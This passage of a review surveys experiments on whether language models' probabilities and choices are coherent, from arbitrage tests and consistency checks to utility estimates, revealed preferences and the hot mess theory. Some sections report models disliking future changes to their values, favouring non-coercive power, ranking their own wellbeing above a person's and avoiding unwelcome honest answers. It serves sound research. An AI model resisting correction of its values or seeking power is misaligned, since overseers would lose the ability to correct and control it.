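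More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between arbitrage profit and the Brier score was 0.91. But Brier scores differed little, ranging from 0.1966 to 0.2157, while profits varied by a factor of about 100. Daily returns are hard to predict, so no forecaster could do much better than the rest. If the scaled returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster that knew only this would score about 0.205.

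Part of the correlation is also automatic, because for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set would get a better Brier score whatever happened. For Mistral Small 3.2, the difference is at least 0.0028 per event, about 15% of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst scores.

### Linked questions and stray remarks

Questions about how events relate make the models' answers less coherent. In one variation, Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two stocks and added 16 questions about both at once, such as the probability that each would fall by more than one standard deviation. The extra questions raised the profit by 0.00244 on average, which is more than the model's original score.

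Some increase is expected, because a trader can ignore extra events and so never does worse for having them. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about one stock and four about both stocks. In the linked sets, but not the others, the joint events added up exactly to one of the single-stock events. Profits were 0.00097 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison of questions about two days.

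An arbitrage profit therefore describes a model's answers to a particular list of questions. A model that scores 0.002 on 14 events about one stock could score much higher on a richer list. Andrews and Sarkar also haven't shown that the 15 models would rank in the same order with different prompts or on subjects other than stocks.

Irrelevant remarks also had a large effect, in some cases raising the profit about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. Incoherence rose when the person mentioned that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. It rose most when they expressed optimism, or when they admitted to knowing little about forecasting but guessed a probability of around 70%.

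The guess could do this by pulling every estimate towards the same number. If a model moves each of its estimates a tenth of the way towards 0.7, the probabilities of an event and its negation that used to add up to 1 will now add up to 1.04, which gives a trader a guaranteed profit of at least 0.02. This happens because the requester attached the same guess to events that cannot all have a probability of 70%.

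Relevant information did not reliably help. A table of how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced the profit. An instruction to count those frequencies and then adjust them by judgment increased it, and so did a news headline about the company.

Asking about all 14 events in one prompt was the most effective change. GPT-OSS-120B's profit then fell almost to zero, and rounding could explain most of what remained. Pairing each event with its complement also helped, but pairing events that were not so closely related made the answers less coherent. So the model can apply the rules of probability to these events when it sees them together, but fails to when it sees one at a time and would have to work out for itself which other questions its answer must agree with.

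### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

A coherence test can be run before the outcome is known. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about stock returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead, and found mean profits between 0.007 and 0.008. Nobody will know for years how accurate those forecasts were. If coherent forecasters are generally accurate, a test like this could help people decide which long-range forecasts to trust.

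In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether the probabilities language models state are coherent. They took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles, using only events that had been resolved by August 2024. They then used GPT-4o to write logically related questions and applied ten checks to the models' answers. One check requires the probabilities of a statement P and its negation to add up to 1. Another requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of "P and Q".

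Unlike the score that Andrews and Sarkar use, their arbitrage score assumes that prices move by a logarithmic rule as the trader buys. It therefore gives the same error more weight near 0 and 1, as does the alternative that Hess and Levine discuss. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation score about 0.01.

Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if it scored at least 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from the forecasting sites and 56% of the checks that only reworded a question.

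Across the forecasters they tested, inconsistency was correlated with a worse Brier score, but the strength of the relationship depended heavily on the check.

| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "P and Q" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "P or Q" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

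The conditional check did best, perhaps because passing it takes some understanding of how events affect each other. A forecaster can pass the negation check by answering 50% to everything.

These correlations partly reflect general ability, since more capable models tend to be both more consistent and better at forecasting. Error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores, not much lower than those for the combined arbitrage score. Paleka and colleagues also tested few forecasters and left out those that did worse than answering 50% every time.

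A more telling experiment tests whether making a forecaster more consistent also makes it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini a question and some related ones, adjusts the answers until they are coherent, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. The adjustment made the system more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy.

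This is consistent with the theorem that the nearest coherent probabilities always score better, because the theorem concerns the total score for a set of answers, and the score for any one of them can get worse. When an agent moves from credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A to 0.55 and 0.45, its total penalty falls, but if A is true, its penalty for A alone rises from 0.16 to 0.2025.

High consistency is therefore some evidence that a model forecasts well, but only because the two usually go together in models not trained or adjusted to pass the consistency checks.

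### Training for coherence

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) takes the reverse approach, training a model to be accurate and testing whether it becomes more coherent. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 52,000 forecasting questions that they generated from news articles. They rewarded it for correct answers and well-judged confidence, but not for consistency.

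The trained model did better on the checks from Paleka and colleagues, though it's not entirely clear by how much. The main text reports a 44% improvement in the arbitrage score, but the detailed results in the appendix give 15%, which matches the average of the ten checks listed there. Violations of the "P and Q" check fell by 75%. But violations of the negation check, which tests one of the simplest rules of probability, rose by 46%, even though the model had become a better forecaster.

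Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained for coherence more directly. *From Drift to Coherence* studies what happens when a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times in a row and can see its previous answers. These answers contain no new information about the world, so a coherent agent should not expect them to shift its probabilities in any particular direction. Statisticians call this the martingale property. For example, if the agent expects to be more confident in option A after five more answers, it should be more confident now.

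Llama-3.1-8B violated it on a test of common sense, where its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues mostly prevented the drift by starting the prompt with five answers that the model had given independently. They also fine-tuned models with a penalty for drifting, and report that this substantially reduced the drift without making the answers less accurate. A model whose probabilities for one question don't drift could still contradict them in its probabilities for a related question.

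Training also seems to improve how language models learn from real evidence. Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that language models apply Bayes' rule poorly, but do much better after training on the predictions of a Bayesian model, and that the improvement carries over to new tasks.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses the most adversarial method, training a model against a trader that looks for profitable bets. Training reduced the profit the trader could make from the model's probabilities for statements and their negations by a factor of about 100. But in half of the runs the model ended up giving uninformative answers, and Dragonevskiy had to add a term that rewarded calibration, meaning that events given a probability of 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Even then, a larger model with 7 billion parameters achieved near-zero incoherence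 partly by becoming almost certain about most questions.

A forecaster can easily pass the arbitrage test by being certain about everything. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one that is sure every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Its probabilities are all 0 or 1 and never contradict each other, so its arbitrage profit is zero on any list of events. A developer who wants useful probabilities must therefore also test them against actual outcomes, at least on questions whose answers are already known.

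### Whether a stated probability is a credence

These experiments measure the probabilities a model states. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that these may not correspond to anything the model believes. If they don't, a contradiction between them might be closer to an error in the text than a flaw in an agent's reasoning.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, consider whether language models have beliefs at all. They distinguish an irrational agent, which violates norms that apply to it, from something like a toaster, to which the norms don't apply. They argue that a belief is a representation that is defective if it is false. A model that has only learned to predict text does not have such representations, because its internal states need only help predict the next word, whether or not they are true. But developers usually train models further,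 and often reward truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the internal states of a model trained this way can come to count as defective if they are false, which makes them beliefs. Coherence norms then apply to the model, as they do to people, because incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate.

They also propose a way to measure a model's credences without asking for a number. We ask the model whether a proposition is true, and look at the probabilities it assigns to its possible replies:

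credence = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

For example, a model might give a probability of 0.54 to "yes" and similar replies, 0.06 to "no" and similar replies, and 0.40 to saying that it can't answer. Its credence in the proposition is then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9. This may differ from the number it would write if we asked how likely the proposition is, just as a person can be confident of something and still misjudge the odds when asked for a number. The method assumes that the model answers sincerely, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that it would not work on a model that lies.

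Dragonevskiy also found contradictions using a version of this kind of measurement on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models' credences were already nearly coherent when all the questions had the same format, but a trader who used negations or compared different formats could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

Dragonevskiy offers an explanation for the effect of format. Suppose half of the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it write formally 70% of the time, and those who deny it write informally 70% of the time. A perfect predictor of this text will give the claim a probability of 0.7 when the question is formal and 0.3 when it is informal. A trader can sell it a ticket on the claim at 0.70 and buy one back at 0.30, gaining 0.40 whether or not the claim is true.

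Style is evidence of who is writing, so the predictor hasn't made a mistake about the text. But a user's choice of style is not evidence about whether the claim is true, and more data of the same kind would not remove the contradiction. Hofweber and colleagues raise a related difficulty. When a model contradicts itself, it may be failing to meet the standard of truth, or it may be correctly reproducing contradictory text.

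The philosopher Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a next-word predictor's stated probabilities are bound to be incoherent. In Goldstein's example, A and B cannot both be true, and the model gives some probability to each of three views of how likely they are.

| Weight the model gives the view | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
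| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. But if the model always writes the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, its answers will be 30% for A, 40% for B and only 30% for "A or B", because two of the views share that last figure. On bets that pay 100 dollars, it would buy A for 30 dollars and B for 40, sell "A or B" for 30, and lose 40 dollars whatever happened. If it picked its answers at random according to the weights, they would contradict each other even more often. A person with the same doubts would average the three views and say 21%, 25% and 46%, which is coherent.

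The argument works only if the model remains undecided about which number to write. Goldstein thinks it will, because training discourages extreme predictions about the next word. The results for GPT-OSS-120B count against this. Andrews and Sarkar ran it at a setting that selects words partly at random, and it still gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time. A model that reasons before it answers can average several views and then write the result with near certainty. The hundredfold differences in profit between models also suggest that generating text word by word doesn't determine how incoherent a model will be, since all of those models do it. Goldstein's argument is a good reason to expect some contradictions between separate sessions, but not to expect large ones.

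Goldstein accepts that a model could be coherent within one conversation, where it can see its earlier answers and adjust later ones to fit. This is roughly what happened when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events together. If each conversation counts as a separate agent, contradictions between sessions are no more irrational than disagreements between 14 people. But whoever pays for the bets would lose the same amount either way, so the comparison across sessions is still the relevant one for a company that runs thousands of copies of a model.

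Goldstein also argues that even if a model has coherent internal probabilities, they do not play the role of beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to combine with desires to guide action, whereas a language model selects words by how probable they are. But Goldstein admits that a model could in principle have learned to weigh outcomes by their value in the course of predicting words, so the question can't be settled from the architecture alone.

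Andrews describes an experiment by Yamin and colleagues (2026) that gives some direct evidence on whether the probabilities a language model states guide its choices. The researchers asked models for probabilities in decision tasks and compared them with what the models chose. The stated probabilities did not fully explain the choices.

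## Experiments on the choices language models make

The probabilities a model states don't fully explain its decisions, so researchers also test the decisions. They have given models budgets to divide, gambles to accept or refuse, states of the world to rank, and tasks to choose from and then carry out.

### Dividing a budget

Andrews describes an early test of this kind, which Chen and colleagues ran in 2023. They asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to divide budgets between two goods in decisions about risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than that of human subjects in comparable experiments. On average, cutting its budgets by 0.3% would have been enough to remove every contradiction.

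GPT-3.5 was a weak model by later standards, and its score is partly due to the test being easy. When there are only two goods, any set of purchases that violates GARP includes two that contradict each other directly, so the test can't detect an agent whose contradictions appear only in longer cycles. Andrews thinks the test was hard enough for its purpose, but that tests with more goods and more budgets could reveal more.

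Consistency also depends on the role the model is given. According to Andrews, Wen (2025) found that models satisfy GARP much less often when the prompt assigns them a role such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert". A model that only swapped its own preferences for an economist's would still satisfy GARP within that role, so the role seems to make the model's choices less consistent as well as change its preferences.

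### Choosing between gambles

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested several families of models on each of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms separately. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

- Completeness: the model chooses between two options, such as 100 dollars today and 105 dollars tomorrow, and then sees them in the opposite order. It fails if it won't decide or if its choice changes.
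- Transitivity: the model compares three options in pairs, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent with the same result. It fails if its answers form a cycle.
- Continuity: the model chooses between 20 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays either 30 or 10 dollars. The chance of getting 30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of 5, and the model should change its choice only once.
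- Independence: the model compares two options, then compares them again after both have gained the same chance of a third outcome. Its preference should stay the same.

Models that reasoned in writing before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. This held across model families and sizes.

The continuity and independence tests are less demanding than they sound. Both include an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so the model can pass by doing arithmetic, whatever it would otherwise prefer. In the published example of the independence test, one option offers a 67% chance of $30 and the other a 67% chance of $20, and both pay $10 otherwise. The $30 option is better or equal in every case, so even someone with the preferences Allais found would pass.

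An agent that refuses to take any risk of getting only 10 dollars would also pass the continuity test, even though it violates continuity. It would take the certain 20 dollars until the chance of 30 reached 100%, and then switch once. Andrews points out that continuity has no implications for a finite set of choices, so no test of this kind could detect the violation.

Tak and colleagues also studied choices without any instruction to maximise money, mostly using Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. The model accepted a gamble almost exactly when its expected value was higher than the certain amount. However, it strongly preferred a bet with known 50% odds to a similar bet with unknown odds. If it has this preference whichever outcome wins the bet, no single set of probabilities can explain its choices.

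Emotional prompts changed Qwen3's preferences a great deal. It almost never gambled when told to act afraid, and when told to act angry it took some gambles that were worth less than the certain amount. Yet its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, so a model can have very different preferences under two prompts and still be fairly coherent under each.

One published reasoning transcript raises doubts about whether such choices express preferences at all. Qwen3 had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. It wrote that an AI can't receive money, speculated about which answer the user expected, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answered that it preferred the $30.

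Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, avoid written reasoning altogether. A language model gives every possible next word or symbol a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the only likely answers are A and B, with scores u(A) and u(B), the probability of A is

P(A) = exp(u(A)/τ) / (exp(u(A)/τ) + exp(u(B)/τ))

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. This is exactly the formula for one of the standard random-utility models in economics, with the scores as utilities. Economists have to infer a person's utilities from their choices, but anyone with access to an open-weight model can read its scores directly.

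The formula also shows that some of a model's inconsistency comes from its temperature setting. If A scores 1 higher than the other option, the model picks A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. An operator can therefore make a model look more consistent by lowering the temperature, without changing which option it ranks highest.

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between assets. For example, one might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The models' rankings were transitive or nearly so, and the models rejected assets that were clearly worse. But moving an asset within the list could change its score, and adding a third asset that was worse in every respect could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

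Under the random-utility model, adding an option should leave the odds between the others unchanged. If a model picks A 60% of the time and B 40%, and almost never picks C when it is added, the odds between A and B should still be 3 to 2. Buchanan and Foster found that adding an option mostly affected the strength of a preference and not its direction, so it changed the model's choice only when the model was close to indifferent.

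All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested were risk averse, whereas Qwen3 was close to neutral when Tak and colleagues offered it simple gambles. Buchanan and Foster's models couldn't calculate expected values in writing before they answered, and the questions were about investments, on which most published advice favours caution. Either difference could explain the contrast. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a model's attitude to risk in one format will be the same in another.

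### Ranking states of the world

Choices about money are easy to score, but arguments about power-seeking depend on AI systems' preferences more generally. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier, to compare outcomes from a list of 500. Each question described two states of the world, and the model had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which it would prefer.

The list contains 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. Mazeika and colleagues first asked about a random selection of pairs and fitted the Thurstonian utility model to the answers. They then concentrated on pairs with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far, and refitted the model after each round.

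Models that did better on the MMLU exam looked more like expected utility maximisers on every measure of coherence.

| What was measured | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Average confidence in choices | 0.80 |
| Probability of a cycle (logarithm) | −0.79 |
| Error of the fitted utility model | −0.77 |
| Departure from expected utility, stated odds | −0.91 |
| Departure from expected utility, unstated odds | −0.77 |
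| Choosing the highest-utility option in free text | 0.87 |

For the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. However, the results for confidence, cycles and fit overlap, because a model that chooses more decisively according to a single ranking will automatically produce fewer cycles and fit a utility function better.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the models value gambles at their expected utility. They had the models compare gambles with other outcomes and estimated a utility for each gamble. If receiving $100 has a utility of 0.6 and receiving nothing has a utility of −0.4, a 50% chance of $100 should have a utility of 0.1. The gap between estimated and expected utility was smaller in more capable models, including when the models had to work out the odds themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average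 of the utilities for individual candidates.

In the free-text test, models answered questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility a little over 60% of the time, which is evidence that their rankings extend beyond questions with two labelled options. In over a third of cases, however, their free-text answers disagreed with the rankings estimated from those two-option questions.

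Some of the trend with capability might come from weaker models' tendency to pick the same answer label whatever the options are. Mazeika and colleagues pooled the answers from both orders of each pair of options, so a model that always answered "A" would have a cycle probability of 25%, like an agent with no preferences. If larger models are less prone to this habit, they will look more transitive even if their underlying rankings are no better.

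Other evidence suggests that the rankings don't come only from how the researchers pooled the answers. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal state as it read a description of the outcome. The probes did little better than chance on a model with 1 billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion they predicted the model's choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

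They also checked whether the utilities depended on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long passages of code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were highly correlated across these variations.

Utilities measured under two wordings can be highly correlated even if many pairs of outcomes switch order, because the list includes outcomes as far apart as a coffee mug and an asteroid strike. Suppose that true utilities have a standard deviation of 1 across the list, and that each wording adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The utilities measured under two wordings would then have a correlation of 0.92, but two outcomes whose true utilities differed by 0.2 would be ranked in opposite orders 43% of the time. The checks show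 that the broad ranking is stable, which matters most for predicting what a model would do when a lot is at stake. They give less evidence about whether a trader could exploit close comparisons by changing the wording.

### Means, ends and changes to a model's values

Instrumental convergence requires an agent to value things as means to other things. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this with 20 short scenarios. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he does, he has a 70% chance of promotion and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%. Suppose a model gives the promotion a value of 1 and burning out a value of 0. If it values Bob's effort only for its results, it should value working hard at 0.7 and not working hard at 0.2.

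Models with higher MMLU scores had utilities that fitted this pattern better, with a correlation of −0.66 between the score and the error. The fit was poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the pattern depends on how likely one outcome actually is to lead to another. Bostrom's version of the argument relies on this kind of means-ends structure. But a model could also have learned from its training text that people approve of hard work, without deriving the value of hard work from the promotions it leads to. The scenarios also concern what is good for Bob, not what would help the model achieve its own goals.

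The experiment on changes to a model's values is closer to Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity. Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes and described a future in which the model's preference between them had reversed. They then compared the model's estimated utility for that future with the size of the reversal, measured as the difference in utility between the two outcomes. More capable models assigned lower utility to large reversals than to small ones. The correlation between MMLU scores and acceptance of such changes was −0.64.

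A less worrying interpretation is possible because the largest reversals involve outcomes that nearly everyone ranks far apart, such as receiving a kayak and a global catastrophe. A model might dislike a future in which it prefers the catastrophe because that would be a terrible thing for an AI to want, not because it wants to protect its current goals. Testing reversals on matters of taste would help distinguish these explanations. Mazeika and colleagues also say their results don't show current models actively resisting changes.

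The results on power were mixed. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI, and compared the scores with the models' utilities. The association with non-coercive power was positive in most models. It was slightly stronger in more capable models, but its correlation with capability was 0.33, which could easily be due to chance with only 23 models. For power that requires physical force, the association fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.52.

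Some of the study's most quoted findings concern exchange rates. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues calculated these rates by fitting a curve to the utility of N units of each good:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). The rate can therefore be large because the model strongly favours one good, or because a is small and the model barely responds to quantity. If the values of b differ by 0.7, the rate is about 2 when a is 1, but more than 10 when a is 0.3. One of the rates for named individuals is 6.4 × 10²¹, which is more likely to result from extrapolating the curve too far than to reflect a preference the model would act on.

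More capable models were not more coherent in every respect. When Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between 1,000 dollars now and a larger sum later, the more capable models discounted the future in a way that was closer to a hyperbolic curve. An agent with hyperbolic discounting changes its mind as time passes. Suppose it divides the value of a payment t months away by 1 + 0.1t. It prefers 1,000 dollars now to 1,150 in two months, which is worth only 958 to it. But if both payments are a year further off, they are worth 455 and 479, so it prefers the later one. It would then pay a little today to get the later payment, and a little more in a year to switch back.

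### Preferences that forced answers can't show

Several of these studies report on completeness, but they use the word differently. Tak and colleagues check whether a model gives the same answer when the options are swapped. Buchanan and Foster measure how much of the model's probability falls on the permitted labels, so a model that always answers "A" or "B" counts as complete. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as the sign of completeness. None of them uses Thornley's test of slightly improving one option.

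A gap in preferences can also look like noise in the Thurstonian model. Suppose a language model picks a Fabergé egg over a wedding album half the time, and adding a dollar to the egg raises its average utility by 0.1. The language model should then pick the egg 76% of the time if the variance of each utility is 0.01, but only 51% of the time if each variance is 4. An agent that can't compare the two items would also stay near 50%, so the fitted Thurstonian model would represent its gap as a large variance.

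Researchers could tell these cases apart by also offering a choice between the egg plus a dollar and the egg alone. An agent with a gap would still choose the egg plus a dollar nearly every time. The Thurstonian model with a variance of 4 treats the noise in the two utilities as independent, so it predicts that the agent would do so only 51% of the time. Such comparisons could easily be added to existing experiments.

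### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model that says it prefers a kayak to a horse, but receives neither, is expressing what economists call a stated preference. A revealed preference is what an agent picks when it has to carry out its choice. In people, the two often differ. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, cite Shen, Clark and Mitra, who found a substantial gap between the values language models state and the actions they choose.

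Wang and colleagues gave 20 models from ten providers choices that they had to act on. The model wrote "A" or "B" on the first line of its answer and then did what it had chosen. There were three kinds of choice:

- Amount of work: the model chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors.
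- Questions: the model chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora. The researchers generated the other 20 to elicit the kind of essay that models write when they are free to choose any subject.
- Professional work: the model chose between tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations. The researchers cut off its response after 300 tokens (a few paragraphs), but the model didn't know that they would.

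The models preferred the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. They nearly always preferred the questions based on their own free writing, and they avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. In professional work, they favoured scientific and technical tasks over real estate. Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't obviously explain many of these preferences, since developers reward models for doing tedious work. The choices determined what the model did next, but it is unclear whether doing a dull task has any downside for a model, or whether it works less hard on tasks it would not have picked.

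Wang and colleagues measured coherence by counting how often a model's choices among three questions or tasks formed a cycle. More capable models had fewer cycles for the questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between cycle probability and an index of general capability. They also had stronger preferences, with correlations of 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for professional tasks. These results extend the pattern found by Mazeika and colleagues to newer models and to choices with consequences.

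Position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, complicates the result. Wang and colleagues estimated it with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option i a score β(i):

log odds of choosing i over j, with i listed first = β(i) − β(j) + α

If α is zero, the order makes no difference. Wang and colleagues convert these scores to the Elo scale that chess players use, on which 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. For Llama 3.3 70B, α was 964 points on the professional tasks. Given two tasks that it would otherwise choose equally often, the model would choose the one listed first with odds of 257 to 1.

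The direction of the bias could change with the type of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option when choosing between questions and the first when choosing between professional tasks. Models that reasoned before answering had much less bias. On professional tasks, their bias averaged about 100 points, compared with 417 for other models.

Wang and colleagues showed each pair once, in random order, so a model that always picked the first option would again form cycles in about a quarter of its triples. When they left out models with a bias of 200 points or more, the correlation between capability and cycle probability weakened.

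| | Models left | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 14 | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| Professional tasks | 13 | −0.25 | 0.42 |

The trend for questions mostly remains, but its rank correlation is no longer statistically significant (−0.43, p = 0.13). For professional tasks, there is no longer clear evidence of a trend. With 13 models, only a correlation stronger than about −0.55 would be significant at the 5% level, so a moderate trend could still exist. The increase in the strength of preferences is better evidence here, because Wang and colleagues calculated it after removing the estimated effect of position.

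Wang and colleagues consider the results for all 20 models more representative, because cycles are incoherent even if position bias causes them. This is a good argument if the question is whether a trader could exploit the model, since the trader can choose the order of the options. It is less convincing if the question is whether more capable models have more coherent goals, because a model that stops favouring the first option becomes more consistent without necessarily having better-organised aims.

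### Inferring goals from decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices fit the probabilities they gave, which none of the experiments above did. They gave four models hypothetical medical cases and asked how likely it was that the patient had a certain condition. Separately, they asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer the decision.

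They then looked for the costs that best explained each model's decisions. Suppose that diagnosing a healthy patient costs 1, missing an illness costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, the expected costs are

diagnose: 1 − p
rule out: 4p
defer: 0.5

A model with these costs should diagnose the illness when p is above 50%, rule it out when p is below 12.5%, and defer in between. If no set of costs explains most of its decisions, the model isn't minimising expected cost under the probabilities it states.

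| Model | Using the costs it reported | Using the best-fitting costs | Best-fitting costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The figures are the percentages of decisions that matched. Yamin and colleagues describe the models' consistency as substantial but imperfect, while Wang and colleagues call it only moderate. Even "moderate" may overstate it, because some models deferred in almost every case. A program that could print only the word "defer" would make the same choices as a coherent agent that saw very little downside to deferring.

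The models described their own priorities poorly, typically overstating how much more weight they gave to avoiding a missed illness than to avoiding a false alarm. If a developer asks a model what it is trying to achieve, the answer may therefore be a poor predictor of its decisions.

Putting models' own probabilities into their prompts made their decisions more consistent, but it also changed the penalties that explained those decisions. The models deferred less, as if the penalty for deferring had increased. This is strange for an expected utility maximiser, because the probabilities came from the models and contained no new information about the patient.

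Yamin and colleagues found the same problem when they gave the models the correct probability. They predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if the new number changed its beliefs but not its costs. The predictions had a slightly negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). When they allowed the costs to change too, the correlation rose to 0.75, although this is partly because they estimated the new costs from the decisions they were predicting. For these models, then, the division between beliefs and preferences depends on the prompt, whereas expected utility theory requires it to stay fixed.

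Telling a model which costs to use worked better. The costs implied by its decisions usually moved towards the requested ones, but for GPT-5 they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

### Exploitation and repair

According to Andrews, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) pointed out that language models' incoherence exposes them to Dutch books and money pumps. Andrews takes this, along with the improvement from reasoning that Tak and colleagues found, as evidence that such failings can have real consequences and that developers can reduce them.

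A trader may be able to exploit a model without finding a cycle in its preferences. If Llama 3.3's position bias carried over to trades, someone could repeatedly ask it to pay 1 cent to swap what it had for something equally good, always listing the swap first, and the model would accept nearly every time. An experimenter who pooled the answers from both orders would record the model as indifferent, yet an indifferent agent would refuse to pay. Averaging can therefore hide an inconsistency that would lose the model money.

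The operator can easily fix this weakness by presenting every offer twice, once in each order, and accepting it only if the model agrees both times. The model then keeps what it has whenever its two answers conflict, much like Wentworth's committee whose members each have a veto. As long as its choices are transitive within each order, nobody can money-pump it. But it still has no single ranking, so the fix makes it hard to exploit without making it an expected utility maximiser.

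Developers can also change what a model prefers. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched the target. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, another model played ten citizens with profiles from the US census, who discussed the options and voted. Llama's agreement with the majority rose from 41.7% to 79.6% on comparisons held back from training.

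Both experiments show that developers can move a model's preferences towards a target, but removing contradictions requires a target that is itself coherent. Even if each member of an assembly has consistent preferences, the majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that learned perfectly from such an assembly would learn these cycles too.

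## Repeated runs and expert judgement: do more capable systems fail less consistently?

The experiments on choices mostly found that more capable models contradict themselves less often. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed almost the opposite, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory. Sohl-Dickstein argued that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they have inconsistent goals and constantly sabotage their own plans. If AI follows the same pattern, a superintelligent system is unlikely to pursue a misaligned goal single-mindedly, and its failures will look more like industrial accidents.

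### A survey of researchers

Sohl-Dickstein first tested the theory with a small survey, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) presents alongside its own experiments. The 14 participants had all done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five participants, including one of those four, ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants the hypothesis.

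The instructions include three versions of the question about coherence. How well can we explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to optimise a single fixed utility function? How well does the behaviour fit a consistent set of goals? And to what degree is the entity "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

Within each group (living creatures, organisations and machine learning models), entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Participants also considered the models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

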